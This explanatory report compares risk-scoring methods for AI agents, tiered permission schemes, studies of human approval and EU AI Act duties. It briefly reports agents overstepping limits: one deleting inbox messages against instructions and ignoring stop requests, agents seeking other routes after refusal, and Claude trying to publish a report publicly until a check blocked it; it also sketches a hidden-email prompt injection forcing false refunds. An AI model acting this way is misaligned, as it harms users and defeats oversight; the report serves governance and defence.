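AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, starts with a security flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the software industry's standard severity scale from 0 to 10. It then adds to that score according to what the agent can do. AIVSS is still in development, and OWASP released version 0.8 in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

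The assessor rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. They are the agent's autonomy, its tools, its reliance on natural language, its use of context, its unpredictability, its opacity, its memory, its ability to change identity, its links with other agents and its ability to modify itself. If *C* is the CVSS score and *F* is the sum of the ten ratings, then:

uplift = (10 − *C*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

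AIVSS = (*C* + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working method exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A final score of 9 or more is critical, 7 to 8.9 is high, 4 to 6.9 is medium, and below 4 is low.

Hidden text in a customer's email could make the refund agent issue a false refund. An attacker can do this remotely with an ordinary customer account, and the damage is limited. OWASP gives a flaw with this profile a CVSS score of 5.3 in one of its examples. The agent's autonomy and reliance on natural language each rate 1. Its tools, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory each rate 0.5, and the other three factors rate 0, for a total of 4.5. With the default threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift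 is 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 2.05. Adding this to 5.3 gives a final score of 7.4, which is high. If the shop had partial safeguards, the score would be 6.1, which is medium.

OWASP scores ten example flaws in this way, all without mitigation. On CVSS alone, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. The uplift mainly pushes the scores towards the top of the scale, where flaws are harder to tell apart. It reverses the order of only one pair, whose CVSS scores were 7.4 and 7.1, although OWASP warns that it can change the order of priority significantly.

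The mitigation factor has the opposite effect. If the assessor judges the safeguards to be strong, the highest possible score is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so no flaw can rate above medium. OWASP asks for proof that the safeguards work before anyone uses the lower factors. It describes 0.67 as a provisional figure, reached by consensus, that the project intends to calibrate with real data.

### Why the refund agent gets different results

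| Method | What it scores | Result | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | The agent | Highest rating 3 | High |
| *Recursive Governance* | The agent | 13.2 out of 38 | Lowest of three |
| Cloud Security Alliance | The agent | 16 out of 81 | Medium, from its description |
| AURA | One $180 refund | 45 out of 100 | Medium |
| OWASP | One security flaw | 7.4 out of 10 | High |

The methods disagree partly because they rate different things. An agent can have a serious flaw and still perform most of its actions safely. But the first three methods all rate the whole agent, and their ratings still range from the lowest tier to the highest.

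The main reason is that they treat the $200 limit differently. Suppose the shop raises it to $20,000. The agent's ARC ratings need not change, because the agent could already execute transactions and reach the public. In *Recursive Governance*, impact might rise from 5 to 9, which would increase the score from 13.2 to 20.4 and move the agent up to the middle tier. In the Cloud Security Alliance's method, permission and impact might both rise to 3, giving a score of 36.

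ARC is therefore useful for finding properties that need attention, but it can't show whether a lower refund limit has made the shop's agent safer. *Recursive Governance* can, but a single modest impact rating is enough to hide that the agent emails personal data to strangers. A firm could use ARC's dimensions to decide what to look at and then estimate the amounts at stake separately. It shouldn't mix tiers from different methods in one inventory.

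### The trouble with multiplying ranks

Ratings such as 1 to 5 put risks in order, but a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2, so multiplying two ratings may not give a meaningful score.

If each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 has the same average loss as a risk rated 3 on both, because 10⁵ × 10¹ = 10³ × 10³. Multiplying the ranks gives scores of 5 and 9, which makes the rare catastrophe look much less important than the moderate risk. On scales like these, adding the ranks would be correct, since both risks would score 6.

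OWASP acknowledges part of this problem. It tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to compare severity bands instead of decimals, so 9.4 and 9.7 count as equal. This is sensible advice for reading the finished scores, but the formula has already added ten ranked ratings and multiplied the result. The bands also treat similar gaps differently, since OWASP wants users to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, which fall in different bands.

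The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping the four ratings next to the total, because two systems with the same score can have very different risks. For example, multiplying the ratings gives 18 both for an advisory tool in a critical system with wide access (3, 1, 3 and 2) and for an unimportant system that acts freely with the same access (1, 3, 3 and 2).

### Lost distinctions

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) is the best-known critique of such methods. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, and GovTech's two scales form one. Cox showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can fall in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

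Suppose a firm defines a likelihood of 2 as a 1% to 10% chance per year and a likelihood of 3 as 10% to 50%. An impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000, and an impact of 4 means $100,000 to $1 million. Two risks fall close to the boundaries:

| | Chance per year | Loss | Average annual loss | Impact × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leak of customer records** | 9% | $900,000 | $81,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
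| **Run of false refunds** | 12% | $12,000 | $1,440 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The leak costs 56 times as much on average but gets the lower score. With minimums of 3 and 3, the firm would manage the false refunds but not the leak.

Cox also found that matrices can lead to worse decisions than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse outcomes tend to be rarer. This pattern is likely to be common with agents. The refund agent, for example, may make small mistakes every week but lose the customer database once in many years, if ever.

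Few firms have the data to replace a matrix with real probabilities, so it is reasonable to use ranks to sort a long list quickly. The lack of data is a weaker reason to leave the ranks undefined, because a firm can still write a range of percentages and amounts next to each rating, as in this example, and make a rough estimate of the average loss for any risk near a cut-off. Even a poor estimate would have shown that the leak mattered more than the refunds.

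### Counting the same thing twice

Several formulas count the same property more than once. The Cloud Security Alliance defines impact as the greatest plausible harm given the permissions and autonomy that the firm has granted, then multiplies it by separate ratings for permission and autonomy. *Recursive Governance* illustrates an impact of 10 with an agent that writes directly to a trading system without human confirmation. Write access also raises the tool score, and the lack of confirmation also raises the autonomy rating.

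Multiplying linked factors can make sense. Wide permissions are more dangerous in an agent that nobody supervises, so the combination should score more than the sum of its parts. But that doesn't justify defining one rating in terms of another. With such overlap, if the shop starts approving every refund, an assessor might lower both impact and autonomy, and the score would fall twice because of one safeguard.

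A firm can avoid double counting by rating impact as if nobody will intervene, so that human approval affects only the autonomy rating. Double counting does no harm in ARC, because two 3s have the same effect as one.

### Disagreement between assessors

The ARC paper acknowledges that different users may interpret its scale differently and get different results. This is a serious problem because a single 3 on any of the 12 dimensions makes an agent high risk. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but on each dimension an assessor has a 2% chance of wrongly giving it one. If these errors are independent, the agent has about a 22% chance of being rated high risk (1 − 0.98¹²). The opposite error is less likely for an agent that deserves several 3s, since the assessor would have to miss them all.

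Khoo and colleagues rate one risk inconsistently in their appendix. In the assessment of the research assistant, the risk that missing records make failures impossible to audit appears twice, once with an impact of 1 and once with an impact of 2. Both ratings are too low to matter in this assessment.

In one of OWASP's examples, a similar difference does change the risk tier. An attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goals by exploiting a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1. OWASP rates the assistant's ability to modify itself as 1 because it updates its own goals, and the final score is 7.1, or high. But OWASP's scale reserves a 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change only its own instructions or settings gets 0.5. An assessor who chose 0.5 would get a final score of 6.7, or medium.

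None of the six methods comes with a study of how often independent assessors agree. A firm could run a small one by having two people score the same 20 agents without consulting each other. The ratings on which they differ would show where the definitions need work.

Automated tests are another way to reduce disagreement. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) describes RiskRubric, a service launched in September 2025 that runs automated attacks on AI models, collects public information about them, and converts the results into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. Running the same tests each time should give more consistent results than having two people fill in a questionnaire. But RiskRubric rates models, and the refund agent's risk also depends on its refund limit and its access to customer records.

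### Whether the scores predict harm

None of the six methods has been validated against outcomes in its published documents. The evidence they offer is of other kinds:

- **GovTech:** two hypothetical systems and a fact-checker that its own staff built.
- **ARC:** seven sets of illustrative ratings for typical agents, not assessments of real ones.
- ***Recursive Governance*:** a simulation with 17 invented agents. It tests how one agent's failure spreads to others and whether monitoring detects changes in their reasoning, not whether agents with higher scores do more harm.
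- **AURA:** one sample case, a web agent that fills in sign-up forms. It scores 58, but the paper doesn't give the weights, so nobody can check the calculation. Satta Chiris and Mishra themselves complain that the field lacks empirically validated frameworks.
- **OWASP:** ten invented scenarios.
- **Cloud Security Alliance:** invented examples and a few past accidents that illustrate the tiers.

A score can still be useful without validation, because assessors have to ask the same questions about every agent and record their reasons. But it isn't yet evidence that an agent that scores 30 is more likely to cause harm than one that scores 20, or that a particular cut-off is in the right place.

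Risk scores will be hard to validate even for a firm with good records. If the firm puts stricter controls on its high-risk agents and the controls work, those agents may cause no more harm than the others, and the scores would look useless because the firm had acted on them. A fairer test would also count the harmful actions that controls or people stopped, and compare the totals per thousand tasks across tiers.

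## How the risk tier limits what an agent may do

A risk tier has no effect until someone decides what an agent in that tier may do. The company with the invoice agent has five main options. It can choose not to use an agent, as IMDA points out that software with fixed rules suits some tasks better. It can limit the agent's tools, for example by removing the bank connection so that a clerk has to make the payments. It can also fix the agent's procedure, require a person to approve certain actions, or accept the remaining risk.

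### Dayos: one agent, three tiers

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that handles every internal IT request. Before the launch, it scored each type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each ticket type in a tier:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Rating | Examples | What the agent may do |
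|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Resolve the ticket with the user who sent it, without an engineer |
| **2** | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Accounting category updates, failed connections between systems | Investigate and propose a fix, but act only after a qualified engineer signs off |
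| **3** | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Changes to live systems, security settings and permissions | Nothing |

In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution, which the user can confirm or object to until the ticket is closed. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. Dayos may automate some Tier 3 work within limits once it has tested safeguards such as having several agents verify an action.

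Because Dayos rated each type of ticket rather than the agent as a whole, it could automate password resets without also automating security changes. IMDA's account gives the savings, $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not how often the agent makes mistakes. It doesn't explain how the three scores combine. The question about human review is especially unclear, because if nobody can realistically review a step, that could be a reason either to ban the agent from it or to let the agent proceed alone.

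Dayos argues that errors in Tier 1 do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. This is doubtful for access requests. If the agent mistakenly gives an employee access to salary records, the company can withdraw the access after the audit, but the employee may already have read the records. The user's confirmation does not prevent this, since the user asked for the access. A firm that copies the scheme should define where an access request (Tier 1) ends and a change of permissions (Tier 3) begins.

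### OCBC: an agent that only drafts

Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm, put one strict limit on all of its agents' work. The bank must establish how its clients became wealthy, and staff write this up in a "source of wealth" memo. The agents read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft the memo according to the bank's guidelines.

The agents perform narrow tasks such as extracting figures, drafting and checking. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept a client. People review the work at critical points, including after the financial documents are assessed, and give the final approval.

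Requiring a person to validate every memo means the bank gives up some of the labour savings that Dayos gets from full automation, but no draft can take effect by itself. The remaining risk is that a reviewer relies on a bad draft. A reviewer can catch a wrong figure by checking it against the tax return, but may not notice that the draft leaves out a property.

### Why a permission is safer than a prompt

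The invoice agent has instructions to ask a person about anything over $5,000, but as with OpenClaw, it may bypass or forget them. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox, although the researcher had told it to "confirm before acting", and did not stop when told to.

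IMDA therefore prefers access controls, which block the agent from using a tool or limit it to certain uses, such as reading. The company could set up the bank connection to reject any payment over $5,000 that lacks a clerk's approval. IMDA adds that prompts tend to vary from user to user, while a firm can define a system-level rule once and enforce it everywhere. It still considers model-based safeguards useful for dangers that fixed rules can't describe, such as harmful content.

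Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses a strict version of this for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the HR director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so it can't leak them.

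Access controls have gaps too. A $5,000 limit per payment would not stop the invoice agent from paying a false $12,000 invoice in three payments of $4,000, so the company also needs a daily limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that agents can respect their permissions and still go beyond the task, and that they look for another route when someone refuses a request. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

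### GovTech's three levels of controls

In GovTech's framework, Khoo and colleagues rank controls by how essential they are. Teams must adopt Level 0 ("cardinal") controls as written. They should adopt Level 1 ("standard") controls or adapt them in a meaningful way. Level 2 ("best practice") controls are recommendations for high-risk systems.

A team whose agent is rated low risk can therefore skip some controls, but never the cardinal ones. The weakness is that Level 2 controls, which are meant for the most dangerous agents, are only recommended. A firm could correct this by making them compulsory in its highest tier.

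### Which actions need a person's approval

IMDA suggests approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
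- actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies is similar. According to TechInformed, its examples include system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The agencies also want firms to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Firms also have to decide how long an approval lasts. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reading a file needs no approval by default. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. Permanent permissions save time, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that they widen what the agent can do unchecked without the user noticing. CodeBuddy partly guards against this by asking for approval again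 when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

People can only judge an approval request if they understand it. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification from the approver for high-risk actions. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. A short command may not show everything it will run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script, so approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action.

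IMDA advises firms to block an action by default if no one is available to approve it. This matters because the agents in AURA-Eval often became less careful when nobody could intervene.

### Whether approval lowers the risk

Human approval lowers the risk only if people reject bad requests. Automation bias makes this less likely, and so does alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up.

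In the largest test so far, from Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

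Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But fatigue alone can't explain the result, since they missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

The study also suggests that a second check by a person might add little. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the automated check had allowed. Together, the testers and the automated check would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that the software flagged as doubtful, but the study did not test this. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

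In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence of how carefully they check, because most requests are probably safe. Their response to plans is more informative, as they reject 39% of those Claude presents. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that people object when a request gives them something to judge. This is mildly encouraging for Dayos's second tier, where the engineer reads a diagnosis and a proposed fix instead of a bare command.

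Approval did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those asked to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of the 7. The true protection may be better, because some of the 7 were harmless. For example, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight.

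Another group in the experiment wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never", and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excess actions. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the actions they covered. A tier that requires approval likewise only postpones the decision until the agent asks, whereas a ban like the one in Dayos's third tier doesn't rely on anyone paying attention then.

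Professional developers are not reliably more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check requests less, and those who worked on safety-critical systems were less careful than others on six of seven types of action. The survey relies on volunteers' own reports, so it is better evidence of these patterns than of the exact percentages. If these patterns hold, approval is weakest for more autonomous agents and safety-critical systems, where risk tiers rely on it most.

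### Measuring the reviewers

The override rate, one of the two indicators that IMDA suggests for reviewers, is hard to interpret because a low rate can mean either that the reviewer is lax or that the agent makes few mistakes. If 1 in 100 payments is wrong, even a perfect reviewer has about a 13% chance of rejecting none of 200 payments (0.99²⁰⁰).

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) provide some support for response time, the other indicator, in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference exaggerates how well time alone would identify a careful reviewer. Asking reviewers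 how sure they are would help little, because participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong.

Planted errors, like those in Anthropic's study, test reviewers more directly. A firm can also reduce the number of approval requests. GovTech lets its developers run coding agents in a sandbox, where the agents can use some commands without asking. But sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because each new capability needs configuring.

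### Accepting the risk that remains

After a firm applies its controls, someone has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. IMDA leaves this to the organisation, which should determine whether the risk is "of a tolerable level". Its guidance makes senior leaders responsible for defining permitted uses but does not specify who should sign off on a particular agent's residual risk. PwC Singapore, one of its case studies, makes the owner of each use case accountable and has a separate technology risk team advise on controls. This division is sensible because the people who built an agent have a reason to want it approved.

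No one gives firms a standard for the decision either. Khoo and colleagues tell firms to add measures until the risk is acceptable, and let each firm set that threshold based on its appetite for risk. Two shops with identical refund agents could therefore follow the framework and reach opposite decisions. A shop could also look at the result first and then choose a threshold to fit it. The six cyber agencies come closer to a fixed limit by restricting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but a firm still has to judge which tasks those are.

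A usable standard would state an amount, a period and whose losses count, and the firm would write it down before the assessment. Suppose the invoice company will tolerate an average loss of $20,000 a year. It expects the agent to propose 20 wrong payments a year of $8,000 each, or $160,000 in total, and a clerk must approve every payment. If the clerk catches 90% of the errors, the remaining loss is $16,000, which the company can accept. If the clerk does no better than Anthropic's testers, the loss is about $138,000. A trained clerk would probably do better, but the decision depends almost entirely on the share of errors the clerk catches, which few firms have measured.

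The company's average loss also leaves out harm to outsiders, such as customers whose records the agent leaks. Because they had no say in the decision, the company should set a separate limit on their losses and not offset those losses with its own savings.

### When to assess again

An accepted risk doesn't stay the same. Rajah & Tann's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* reports that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wants firms to evaluate residual risks periodically throughout a system's life. IMDA also lists four kinds of event that should trigger a review:

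| Trigger | IMDA's examples | What it could be for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Model updates, changes to tools | The vendor replaces the model, or the agent gains write access to supplier records |
| **Environmental** | A shift in domain or business context | The company starts to pay suppliers abroad |
| **Performance** | Anomalous behaviour, declining results | The clerk rejects twice as many payments as last month |
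| **Regulatory** | New compliance requirements | A new law requires extra checks on payments |

Under IMDA's scheme, a refined prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment. Firms should sort changes by their effect, not by which part of the agent changes. Deleting the sentence about invoices over $5,000 from a prompt is a small edit, but it removes the only approval step if no access control enforces the limit.

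Changes outside an agent can also make it riskier. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent and trust its actions, which made its excessive access more dangerous. A firm that reviewed only changes to the procurement agent would have missed this, so each new system that depends on an agent should also trigger a review.

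Reassessment can also justify giving an agent more freedom. GovTech first limited its coding agents to its own employees and low-risk systems, without connections to external tools. It is now extending them to other agencies after adding central logging and testing its safeguards with simulated attacks. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* describes the same approach in the cyber agencies' guidance, under which firms start with lower-risk tasks and expand an agent's autonomy only as their security controls mature.

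## What binding law and supervision require

Singapore's framework leaves a firm free to decide how risky its agent is and how much of that risk to accept. Firms that sell or use agents in the EU have less freedom, as do banks in some countries. In the EU, agents fall under the AI Act, which covers AI systems in general, and under older laws on matters such as data protection and discrimination. The EU has no separate law for agents, as Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* points out.

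### How the AI Act classifies an agent

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes extensive duties on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from some others and leaves the rest unregulated. An agent can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety check before sale. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. A provider is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer is a firm that uses a system in its work.

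The European Commission interprets these rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). Under the draft, whether a system falls within a listed use depends only on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. An agent's autonomy and tools are not criteria, and a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by having a person approve each decision.

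The Act's list of high-risk uses gives very different results from the scoring methods that researchers and industry groups have published. The invoice agent is outside the high-risk class because paying suppliers is not a listed use, even though the agent could empty the company's account. The TrustX framework would rate it high because it executes transactions. Conversely, an agent that only reads and ranks job applications is high-risk under the Act, even if a recruiter checks every ranking. The list is meant to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, which does not include a company's loss of its own money.

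A provider can exempt a system that falls within a listed use if the system does only one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the findings
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

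The provider itself assesses whether an exemption applies, but the European Commission wants it to read the exemptions narrowly. Human involvement can help to show that a task is only preparatory. No system that profiles people is exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability, health or performance at work.

The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) still predicts that national authorities will use the guidelines as a benchmark.

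### A hiring agent

Recruitment is one of the listed uses, and the Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| What the system does | Class in the draft | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges applications by email | Exempt | It has no influence on who is selected |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Checks a lawyer's membership number against an official register | Exempt | It confirms a fact |
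| Drafts a job description from skills that a recruiter has listed | Exempt | A person has made the choices that matter |
| Chooses the required skills, then recommends applicants whose CVs match them | High-risk | It affects who is likely to be hired |
| Ranks applicants and presents a "top 5" | High-risk | Recruiters use the ranking as a main input |
| Searches the web for candidates and draws up a shortlist | High-risk | It determines whom recruiters consider |
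| Turns background checks into a risk score | High-risk | It also profiles applicants |

If an employer's agent ranks applicants, books interviews with the top five and acknowledges every application, the whole agent is high-risk. The booking and acknowledgements would be exempt only if separate systems handled them.

The employer couldn't avoid this by splitting the work between a ranking agent and a scheduling agent. The European Commission treats linked components as a single system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, and it gives agentic systems as an example. A scheduling tool can keep its exemption only if it is separable, for example if a recruiter starts it independently after choosing whom to interview.

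One passage of the draft goes further and denies the exemptions to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition that the whole must have a high-risk purpose. The passage also refers readers to a paragraph about natural persons, apparently by mistake, since the rule on linked components is three paragraphs later and does contain that condition. It is more plausible that the condition still applies. Otherwise, an interview scheduler would become high-risk merely because it was built as part of an agentic system.

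### A general office agent

A vendor might sell an agent for "any office task" that can read mail, edit files, manage calendars and browse the web. Most of what it does falls outside the listed uses, but a customer could ask it to pick the best five of 80 CVs.

For such products, the classification depends heavily on what the vendor tells its customers. If the vendor presents the agent as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will deem its intended purpose to include them, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, and the agent is then high-risk. Forbidding use in recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's advertisements show the agent sorting CVs. The agent's tools therefore affect its classification indirectly, because being able to open attachments and compare documents makes recruitment a foreseeable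 use.

Taken literally, this could put most general-purpose assistants in the high-risk class unless their makers write careful exclusions. Two technically identical agents could also be in different classes because one vendor markets its agent more cautiously.

A firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. An employer would probably do this if it set up a standing procedure for ranking CVs with an agent whose vendor clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials. It is less clear whether a single request from one manager would count, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these rules. A practical precaution for employers is to block the agent from the recruitment mailbox, since a written policy depends on every manager remembering it.

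Managing staff is also a listed use. An office agent that assigns work to whoever is free falls outside it, because availability is a neutral criterion. If the agent favours people who respond fastest or have the best ratings, it is allocating tasks by personal behaviour and falls within the listed use. Under the draft, a system also falls within it when a manager formally decides pay, leave or working hours but relies significantly on the system. Allocating desks or moving a lunch break is too minor to count. A small change to an office agent's instructions could easily move it into or out of the listed use.

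### What the provider of a high-risk agent has to do

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. For the hiring agent, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Identify the risks.** The provider looks for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the agent as intended. One is that it ranks women lower because past hiring decisions favoured men.
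2. **Estimate and evaluate them.** This includes foreseeable misuse, such as an employer that automatically rejects everyone outside the top five although the instructions tell it to review all applications.
3. **Add evidence from use.** If customers report that the agent marks down applicants with career breaks, the provider has to evaluate that risk too.
4. **Adopt measures.** The provider first removes or reduces risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for what it can't remove, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

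The provider must also test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand, so it can't choose them to fit the results.

The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, but Article 9 sets no numerical threshold. One provider might accept an agent that overlooks 1 in 50 qualified applicants, while another might accept no more than 1 in 500. The law leaves a gap similar to the one in Singapore's framework, although an authority can later challenge the provider's judgment.

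Official technical standards could narrow the gap. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

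Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the information it supplies. This limit suits a finished product better than an agent that the customer can later connect to new tools. If an employer connects the hiring agent to its payroll system, some of the resulting risks may be ones the provider could not have designed for.

Article 14, which covers human oversight, requires stronger oversight measures for systems that are more autonomous or risky. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The Act doesn't specify how many of the agent's mistakes they must catch, and a recruiter who can override every ranking but rarely looks at one would be a weak safeguard.

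### What the employer has to do

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent and trained people, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must also tell its workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and tell applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then report the results to the authorities.

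This duty applies mainly to public bodies, to private firms that provide public services, and to firms that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses an AI agent for hiring would have to make the assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same agent would not. The private employer may still have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires one when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

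An employer that builds its own hiring agent and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties. This is more likely with agents than with conventional software, because a firm can assemble an agent from a purchased model, some instructions and a few connections.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but most agents have more time. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month. The European Parliament cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay.

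An employer using the hiring agent in the EU does not have to meet any of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. But the Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2026, providers have also had to design agents that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

The original Act also exempts high-risk systems from the duties if they were on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Agents may not keep this exemption for long, since vendors often replace the model or add tools. But the Act doesn't specify whether a new model alone counts as a significant design change, and providers have an obvious reason to argue that it doesn't.

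### Separate duties for the model

The AI Act distinguishes the agent from the general-purpose model inside it. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model based on other criteria, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to.

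The Act counts autonomy and tools as signs of risk, but only when classifying models. An invoice agent built on a systemic-risk model benefits from whatever the provider did to make that model safer, but these rules don't require anyone to assess what happens when the model gets write access to a company's bank account. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* also notes that a model provider's compliance work does not cover an agent that another company builds with the model.

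### Whether the Act misses agents

The TrustX paper claims that the Act's scope "fails to consider agentic AI" because legislators wrote it before agents were common. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that the first views of Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. The law defines an AI system partly by its outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* objects that the Commission didn't settle whether an agent's actions count as outputs.

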